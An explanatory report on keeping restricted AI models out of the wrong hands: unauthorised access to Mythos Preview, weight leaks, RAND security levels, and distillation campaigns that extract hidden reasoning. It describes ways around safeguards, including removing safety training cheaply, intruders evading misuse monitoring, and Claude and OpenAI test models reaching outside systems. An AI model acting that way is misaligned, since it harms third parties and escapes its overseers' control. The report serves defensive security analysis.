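| Day 90 | Day 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The total is lowest with a 45-day deadline. A shorter deadline leaves users exposed without getting the fix out any sooner, and a longer one lets the maker delay the fix. Different numbers would give a different best deadline, so the argument supports having a deadline, but not 90 days in particular.

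### How AI shortens the useful period

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the older approach works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker fixes it before attackers find it themselves, and users can install the fix before attackers infer the flaw from it. They argue that AI weakens all three conditions.

Rediscovery used to look fairly slow. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, estimated that other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a private, unpublished stock within a year. At a constant rate, that is about 1.4% in 90 days. If AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, it would be about 13%. The true figures could be higher, because attackers who rediscover a flaw don't usually announce it. Even without AI, several people can find the same old flaw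 at about the same time. Three teams independently found Meltdown, which had been present in some processors for many years.

In the simplified model, faster rediscovery raises users' losses while the flaw is still officially secret. If those losses rise from 1 to 3 units a day, waiting until day 45 saves 45 units compared with immediate publication, down from 135. The best deadline stays the same, but it would fall to about 23 days if AI also cut the cost of preparing a fix by three quarters.

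Installing a fix is harder to speed up. A patch also helps attackers, who can study what the maker changed. Landolt and colleagues report that the time needed to turn a patch into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Many organisations need longer than that to test a patch before they install it. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell AI or security products, but they would also be among the targets.

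Landolt and colleagues conclude that AI developers should give defenders a new model before anyone else. In their game, defenders must find a flaw, fix it, test the fix and distribute it, while attackers need fewer steps, so giving both sides the same model at once can leave defenders no better off. Their estimates of what each side can do come partly from a panel of language models, so the result is more an argument than a measurement. It also depends on attackers staying a model generation behind while defenders have early access, and a leak could give attackers the new model during that period.

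### The restricted cryptography findings of 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic tried something close to ordinary coordinated disclosure with a mathematical result. Its AI had found a new way to attack some forms of lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic showed the work to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published it on 30 November, alongside *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a new expert panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The panel found that the attack would need vastly more computation than the known attacks on current standards, and those attacks are already far out of practical reach.

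The secret began to come out well before those two weeks were up. *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, from The Information, traces the clues to employees' vague social media posts and to researchers who said they had seen the results. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) observes that the panel's new website, which promised a statement, also fed the speculation. People had noticed the preparations, much as they had with Meltdown, but this time many guessed wrong. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that false claims spread that someone had broken RSA, an older encryption method that protects much of the internet. *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares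 rose more than 15% on the day of publication, apparently because investors believed the rumours.

The more serious secret behind the rumours was that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses don't affect the new standards meant to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They had promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods.

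Private talks about AI companies' cryptography research had been going on since the summer and stayed secret for months, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The NSA asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared that China might steal it. It wanted any further research confined to a small team in close contact with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and that the agency was considering security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work and a first look at significant findings (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*).

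The day before the joint statement, which cites her approvingly, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objected to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure and giving defenders time to respond. But she argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories", so a pause would hold back defenders without stopping adversaries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

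The joint statement supports her argument somewhat, because two companies found weaknesses separately, though possibly not the same ones. Her argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. Keeping the details secret for another six months could protect many systems, even if a rival will eventually make the same discovery. A pause in research is harder to justify that way, because it may also delay the discovery of other weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

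This embargo also has to end differently from one on an ordinary flaw, because organisations all over the world have to replace their cryptography, and officials can't get them to act without revealing that something is wrong. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged an immediate move to the newer methods, sooner than even the companies had expected. It also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). New cryptography can't protect messages that someone has already copied. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own replacement work by several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

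## Unauthorised access to restricted hosted models

To use a restricted hosted model, an outsider has to find a way to send it requests. Several companies and many people handle access to such a model, and a mistake by any of them can let an outsider in.

### From the developer to the account

The developer decides who may use the model, and a cloud host such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft may run it for customers. Suppliers do work for the developer, such as testing models, and may get access before any customer does. Each firm given access chooses which employees can use the model, and they log in through accounts.

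| Link | What has to stay secret | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where unreleased models run and how to reach them | Who is using the model, and for what |
| Cloud host | Its administrators' own logins | That only approved customers can reach the model |
| Supplier | Logins and technical details it received for its work | That staff can reach only what their current job needs |
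| Recipient firm | Unrepaired flaws found with the model | Which employees need access, and when it should end |
| Employee | Passwords and findings | That each request concerns a system they may test |
| Account | The password or key that opens it | That the person logging in is the approved one |

The leak rates of the links add up, so a careful bank can't make up for a careless contractor.

A host may also have its own view of the model's dangers. When Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior US officials, according to press reports collected in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

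The account matters most when the same model behaves differently for different people. In an example OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, an ordinary user who asks for demonstration attack code for a known flaw gets a warning or a refusal, along with an invitation to apply for vetted access. Anyone who steals or borrows a vetted account can therefore get help that ordinary users of the same model can't.

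From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive cyber models to turn on login protection that resists phishing, in which a fake page tricks someone into giving up a password. Enterprise AI World reports that organisations could instead attest that their own login systems had such protection, which leaves OpenAI relying on their word. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limits the programme to authorised defensive work. Compliance with that limit is even harder to verify, since a request to probe a server looks the same whoever owns the server.

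### How outsiders got into Mythos Preview

The public learned of Mythos on 26 March 2026, 12 days before Anthropic announced it. The company's blog software made uploaded files public by default, so anyone could search close to 3,000 unpublished files, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Security researchers Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had separately found the material.

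Many of the files were discarded images and logos, but one was a draft announcement that described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and set out the plan to give it to defenders first. Anthropic blamed human error and closed the store on the day Fortune told it about the problem. By then, people who look for unreleased models knew that this one existed and was worth finding.

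On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a handful of unauthorised users gained access to the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported this on 21 April. The users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models, and one of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined that person's access with a guess at where Anthropic hosted the new model. Details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a start-up that does training work for AI companies, helped them guess.

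Two suppliers therefore contributed to the leak, and no report attributes it to any of the roughly 50 organisations in Glasswing. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". His reasoning matches the survival formula, but a count of the partners' employees would miss the route this leak took.

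The group got in on launch day, but some partners had been using the model since March, according to Mosk's study. Partners had therefore had access for at least a week before the break-in, and the announcement itself may have attracted the intruders. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck Software told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing effectively challenged people to break in, like a hacking contest that people win by showing they got in.

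Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond that supplier or affected its own systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) described the incident as a failure of supplier security as much as of Anthropic's control over the model, because the group exploited the gap between Anthropic's protections and the supplier's.

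### What the group did, and what remains unclear

Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and backed this up with screenshots and a live demonstration. Members reportedly described themselves as curious. SiliconANGLE adds that they avoided offensive tasks, reportedly to escape detection.

That makes their restraint less reassuring. A monitoring system that looks for attempts to write attack code will probably miss an intruder who asks only for harmless things. To catch such an intruder, the developer has to notice that someone unauthorised is using an account.

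The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but it can't show what members did when no reporter was watching. Much of the rest of the story depends on one unnamed person, who also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic has not publicly confirmed that claim. According to Futurism, the source claimed to have permission, through contract work, to use Anthropic's evaluation technology. Even if that is true, that permission would hardly extend to friends in a chat channel. Accounts differ on who those friends were. Tom's Hardware describes a contractor's employee sharing the model with colleagues, while Bloomberg describes members of an online forum.

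The group could still use the model when Bloomberg reported on it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A later article in The Verge, *China may have accessed Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026), says the group had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and cut it off. It isn't clear whether Anthropic detected the breach itself or learned of it from Bloomberg.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation, so there is no public count of the people involved, the requests they sent or any software flaws they found.

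Anthropic could probably have caught them sooner. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told The Verge (2026) that the failure was "entirely imaginable" and of a kind the security industry has dealt with for 20 years. He pointed out that Anthropic can "log and track model use" and that the Mercor breach was already known when Mythos came out. But a contractor who evaluates models is supposed to send them unusual requests, so odd activity from that supplier may not have stood out.

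Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), a technology blog post, argued that either Anthropic had failed badly to protect a dangerous model or the model was not so dangerous. The episode doesn't show which is true, because the group reportedly never tried the model's dangerous capabilities. The post also questioned the assumption that foreign intelligence agencies had not gained access too, and Lindner told Fortune that China already had. Neither offered evidence of this, but an intelligence agency with access would be unlikely to reveal it, as the group did by giving Bloomberg a demonstration.

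The restriction kept out some organisations that obeyed it. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect power grids and other essential systems, had no access to Mythos while the Discord group was using it. The National Security Agency reportedly had access.

### Suspected Chinese access

In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House had imposed its export controls partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim came from one person familiar with the matter. Albergotti could not establish which organisation was involved, how it had gained access or how the White House came to suspect it.

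Anthropic told Albergotti that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when discussing the controls with the company. In its 1 July statement on the lifting of the controls, Anthropic attributed the order to Amazon's report about Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government may have had intelligence that it didn't share with Anthropic, but nothing public confirms the suspicion. Anthropic bars use of its products from within China, but that ban does little to stop someone who works through an intermediary elsewhere.

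No other leak from Glasswing, or from OpenAI's Daybreak or Google's Fairwind, seems to have become public since May. This is only mildly encouraging, because discreet unauthorised use seldom becomes public.

In October, researchers from an outside group called Cathedral used an AI agent to get into some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. They reached meeting notes, job offers and workplace chat messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said they did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Internal messages can contain the kind of technical detail that helped the Discord group guess where to look, although this incident did not involve unauthorised use of a restricted model.

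A withheld model can also affect the outside world when nobody has given an outsider access to it. According to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under internal testing, one of them unreleased, had reached outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

### Recipients who share their access

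Some recipients let outsiders in on purpose. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists whom OpenAI had invited to test its video generator, Sora, put up a web page that let anyone use it. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI was treating artists as unpaid testers and using them for publicity. OpenAI suspended the early-access programme about three hours later and released Sora to paying customers on 9 December.

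The threat of losing access had deterred most science reporters from breaking embargoes, but it meant little to artists who no longer thought the access worth having. The artists wanted attention, so OpenAI found out almost immediately. Because the page only passed requests to a model that OpenAI controlled, OpenAI could stop it without tracking down everyone who had used it.

People who sell or lend an account, by contrast, want the arrangement to last, and so do their customers. No case of a Glasswing or Daybreak member selling or lending an account seems to have become public.

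Some evidence comes from hosted models that were not restricted in this way. In a lawsuit made public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to access its AI services and selling that access to others. A market for such access therefore existed before any of the 2026 programmes. An account that can help with cyberattacks should sell for more, although its owner also has more to lose.

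Shared access can be very hard to spot. A security consultant may legitimately use a restricted model on a client's behalf. If the same consultant runs requests for an unvetted friend, the developer still sees an authorised user logging in with a valid key, and the requests may look ordinary. Login protection doesn't help because no password has leaked.

### How long a leak lasts

Withdrawing hosted access takes little time. In June, Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model, a source familiar with the company told Nolan. Withdrawal can also be selective. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers of the older Mythos Preview kept access after the June order, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it.

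Detecting a leak can take much longer. The Discord group gained access on the day of the announcement and kept it for about two weeks. In the Cathedral case, Anthropic said its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. That is much better, but the case involved ordinary business systems, where an intruder may be easier to recognise than among a model's users.

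Keeping records doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them in time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. One of these incidents happened in January 2026. No outsider was using the model, so it was not a leak, but Anthropic had the transcripts all along and didn't find the incident until August.

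According to Alspach (2026), *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed the set that contained the January incident. It came across that set while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first pass. It found no other cases as serious. A search on that scale is now practical, but someone has to suspect a problem before starting one.

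Developers may have fewer records to search for some customers, because many businesses want zero data retention, meaning that the developer doesn't store what they send or receive. In September, Anthropic introduced a system that combines this with automated monitoring for misuse, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. The monitoring can flag a suspicious request as it arrives, but if it misses one, the developer can't review the text later because it wasn't stored.

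The time to detection can be added to the earlier formula. In the example of 50 organisations with a leak rate of 1% a month each, the total rate, nh, is 0.5 leaks a month, so the developer should expect 1.5 leaks over three months. If it finds and closes each leak after a time D, an outsider still has access at the end of the window only if a leak began within the last D. The chance of that is

1 − exp(−nhD),

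as long as D is no longer than the window. If D is longer, every leak lasts until the end.

| Time to find and close each leak | Expected days of outside use in 3 months | Chance that an outsider has access at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.5 | 2% |
| 14 days | 19 | 21% |
| Longer than 3 months | 68 | 78% |

The chance that at least one leak occurs is 78% in every row. Cutting the time to detection from 14 days to one day reduces outside use by about as much as dividing the leak rate by 13, and it doesn't require the developer to know in advance which organisation will leak. Fast detection helps much less for a journal article or an unrepaired flaw, because outsiders still know the secret after the holder finds the leak.

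But a day of outside use can do more damage than you might expect from the table. According to The Next Web, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had complete, working attack code by morning. An intruder could do the same on the first night and still have the code after losing access to the model.

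## Leaked model weights and distilled copies

Anthropic ended the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview by cutting off its access. If the group had copied the weights, Anthropic would have had no account to close and no logs to read.

Stolen weights also come without many of the safeguards. Some safeguards on a hosted model are separate programs that check requests and answers, and these stay on the developer's machines. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but it is cheap to remove. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

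Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. RAND's study of securing weights (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so a million dollars buys at least 200 billion tokens.

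The owner can ask websites and hosting companies to remove a leaked model. NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, points out that this works better for large or heavily used models, because they are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A government with its own data centre can ignore the request.

### Leaks from 2022 to 2024

Five leaks show the main routes by which weights have got out.

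| Model | Date of leak | Who held the weights | Outside recipients | Time from first sharing to leak | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Stability AI and approved researchers | Not published | Probably under two weeks | Someone posted them on the message board 4chan |
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | The developer | None | Never shared; about 3 days after the service opened | Break-in to the company's code repositories |
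| LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | Meta and approved researchers | Not published | 7 days | Someone posted a download link on 4chan |
| Miqu | 28 January 2024 | Mistral and early customers | Not published | At most about 4 months | A customer's employee leaked a copy, which appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 July 2024 | Meta and launch partners | Not published | Unknown; 1 day before public release | Someone posted a download link on 4chan |

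Meta announced LLaMA, its first widely used language model, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to approved researchers who had applied for access. A week later, anyone could download them. Meta sent takedown requests but defended its release policy. Within another week, a programmer had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop.

Mistral, a French AI company, gave early customers a model it had trained in 2023. An anonymous user posted it under the name Miqu, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of one of those customers. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark meant to help trace it. Mensch didn't demand its removal but suggested the poster might credit Mistral.

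NovelAI is the exception because it had not given its weights to anyone. Hobbyists later blended the stolen weights into other image models, so removing the original file would not have removed the blended models.

The LLaMA weights could have leaked even if no recipient was especially careless. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people by the end of the week, and they had held the weights for an average of three and a half days each, or about 9.6 years combined. One leak would be unsurprising even if each person would leak only once in ten years.

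Nobody can calculate a leak rate from these cases, because they don't show how many recipients there were and they leave out embargoes that held. In 2019, for example, OpenAI shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with outside partners, and no leak of them became public before the full release. The cases also leave out any leaks that nobody publicized.

Four of the five cases also involved weights that outsiders already had, so they provide little evidence about weights that a developer has never shared. As of early 2024, RAND had counted one clear case, and perhaps a second, of a leading model leaking beyond recall. Its examples were LLaMA and Miqu, and neither was stolen from the developer's own servers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lack of reported thefts would therefore be weak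 evidence that nobody has stolen a leading developer's weights.

Recipients seldom need the weights. Software defenders can send requests to a hosted model, as Glasswing's members do. Outside evaluators sometimes want to examine a model's internal calculations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this deeper access can create more opportunities for theft. They recommend tools that let evaluators analyse the model through the developer's service without receiving a copy of the weights. Some techniques for doing this privately are still slow on large models.

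### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal or imitate a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and planting spies. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers of the matching class and every lower one.

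| Level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies when the theft is a top priority |

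SL2 is mostly ordinary security done thoroughly, including keeping weights on servers and off employees' laptops. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At SL3, the developer gives fewer people access to the weights and requires them to use software that makes copying difficult. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, in case one fails.

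SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave it. RAND notes that the weights of leading models take up terabytes. At one megabyte a second, an intruder would need 11.6 days to copy one terabyte. At a tenth of that speed it would take 116 days, longer than a 90-day window, and the developer would have that long to notice. But the limit must be high enough for the model to answer customers. A thief could also shrink the weights before copying them, by storing each number less precisely. The leaked copy of Miqu had been shrunk this way.

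In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security with Claude Opus 4, aiming to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. This corresponds roughly to SL3. Anthropic did not claim to stop states that specifically targeted the company, or employees with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. Mythos, which came out almost a year later, is a much more attractive target for a state. Outsiders can't easily check what level a company has reached because, as RAND accepts, companies can't responsibly publish everything about their defences.

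Strong security at the developer also protects only the developer's copy of the weights. If the developer gives the weights to a customer whose systems are at SL2, a thief can steal them from the customer. The same applies to a cloud company that runs the model on its own machines.

A rival can also benefit from stealing the methods used to build a model, even without its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers these methods, which employees may remember and pass on in a short conversation. The thief still has to find the data and computing power to train a model, so this kind of leak usually takes longer to become dangerous.

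### How distillation works

An outsider can also copy part of a model's ability by asking it questions. In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers many prompts, and a developer trains a weaker "student" model to give the same answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

Training proceeds one token at a time. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

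L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives it a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to L. If the probability rises to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22.

The original distillation method, from 2015, trained the student model on all the probabilities the teacher model gave to possible outputs. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, explains that hosted services don't reveal enough information to do this. Outsiders therefore train on the teacher's text, which carries less information but still works.

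Distilling a model can be cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 turning the smallest version of LLaMA into an assistant called Alpaca. They trained it on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model.

A single request made for distillation can look the same as ordinary paid use. The developers' terms forbid customers from building competing models this way, but a developer usually has to see thousands of related requests to tell what they are for.

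### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies used resellers to get around Anthropic's ban on use in China, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

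By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives figures for five.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
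| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

In July, DeepSeek sent Claude about as many requests every four hours as Anthropic's February account had attributed to it in total. Not all of them were meant to produce training data, because DeepSeek and Moonshot were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers. They saved at least some of these exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts from data sellers, so it could learn from Claude's answers without sending the requests itself.

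These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused developers and supports US limits on selling them chips. Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from technical records, and other AI companies have described similar activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that the company first saw in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing text that OpenAI hides. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

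A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, including the approaches it abandoned and how it corrected its mistakes. Developers usually show customers only a summary of this reasoning, partly because the full version makes better training material.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives the results of Anthropic's own test. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. When trained on summaries instead, it scored 71.8%, which is 43 fewer problems solved. These scores don't show how much the student gained from Claude overall, since it may already have been good at programming.

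Developers have now made the reasoning much harder to extract. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that distillers now collect around 90 to 99% less data. If Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day fell by that much, 30,000 to 300,000 would remain. At those rates, collecting as much as MiniMax had by February would take between six weeks and 14 months. 许 adds that Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, so the defences also cost it revenue.

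OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes similar work. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts in an internal test succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers also lose access to the reasoning, which is often the first sign that an automated task is going wrong.

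A low success rate is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. Anthropic describes a developer that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. At a success rate of 0.2%, a test of that size would find about 24 working techniques. Defenders therefore need to notice the test, or block those techniques before the larger campaign begins.

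New gaps also keep appearing. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its protections after researchers published a way to recover hidden reasoning from its models, Anthropic's and Google's. That same month the security firm Xint found that one feature of OpenAI's service still exposed this reasoning. *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it recovered, so its finding does not show how useful that reasoning would have been for training.

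### How much ability carries across

Early distilled copies were less capable than they looked. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. On tasks poorly covered by the training examples, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

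Interconnects argues that distillation helps Chinese developers but is not crucial to their success. Its author, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes that training a model on another model's answers can unexpectedly make it worse. Developers also increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at problems. The model has to make those attempts itself, so the developer still needs a lot of computing power.

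The essay came out in February, when the known campaigns were smaller. It described DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible but estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to make a meaningful difference. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at the comparable stage of training. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as the essay assumed, they totaled 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. More data doesn't solve the problems that Interconnects describes, but a developer with that much can throw most of it away and keep the best.

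Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could significantly improve programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also found that a distilled model, which does not inherit the original model's safeguards, could help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to the distilled model learning to reason better in general.

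If that is right, it is a problem for the strategy of withholding a dangerous model while selling a safer version to everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable's safeguards can block requests for attack code, but someone distilling the model may learn something useful from its answers to ordinary programming questions.

The safeguards did help against a more direct attempt. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. One developer's safeguards can therefore fail to keep a capability from a distiller who can get it elsewhere.

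Distilling a restricted model is harder, because an intruder can't hide among millions of customers. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 by September. Suppose an intruder takes over one approved account and sends 1,000 requests a day, a little more than each of Alibaba's accounts averaged at its peak. Over a 90-day window that would yield 90,000 exchanges, fewer than the number Interconnects dismissed in DeepSeek's case. A distiller might still learn something from 90,000 well-chosen exchanges, particularly about one narrow skill. If the distiller publishes the student model's weights, nobody can recall that copy either.

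## Rival models that end the head start without a leak

Even if no recipient leaks and nobody steals the weights, the head start ends once attackers can get a comparable model from someone else. A developer can't prevent this by choosing its recipients carefully, so its rivals' progress limits how long early access can be useful.

Whether another model counts as comparable depends on the task. Commey defines a substitute as adequate for one specified capability, so a model might be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out a whole attack on its own.

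### The students who reproduced GPT-2

In late August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. The students had no previous experience with language models, though they worked with two colleagues at Brown. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 more than two months later.

The students' model approximated GPT-2. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its training text, so the students gathered their own from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and they adapted the code of Grover, a similar model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. They argued that delaying GPT-2's release made sense only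 if the model was hard to replicate, and that their work had shown it was not.

A student in Munich, Connor Leahy, also replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish after talking to other researchers. OpenAI's own account of the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), concedes that motivated people could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI published the model. OpenAI had found little sign of misuse by November, so losing the head start seems to have done no great harm. But it was mostly watching public forums, where a capable group would be unlikely to discuss its plans.

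### How close GPT-5.5 came to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its researcher Logan Graham expected other companies to release similar models in six to 18 months, Axios reported. On 30 April, 23 days later, the UK government's AI Security Institute published its test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale to the public.

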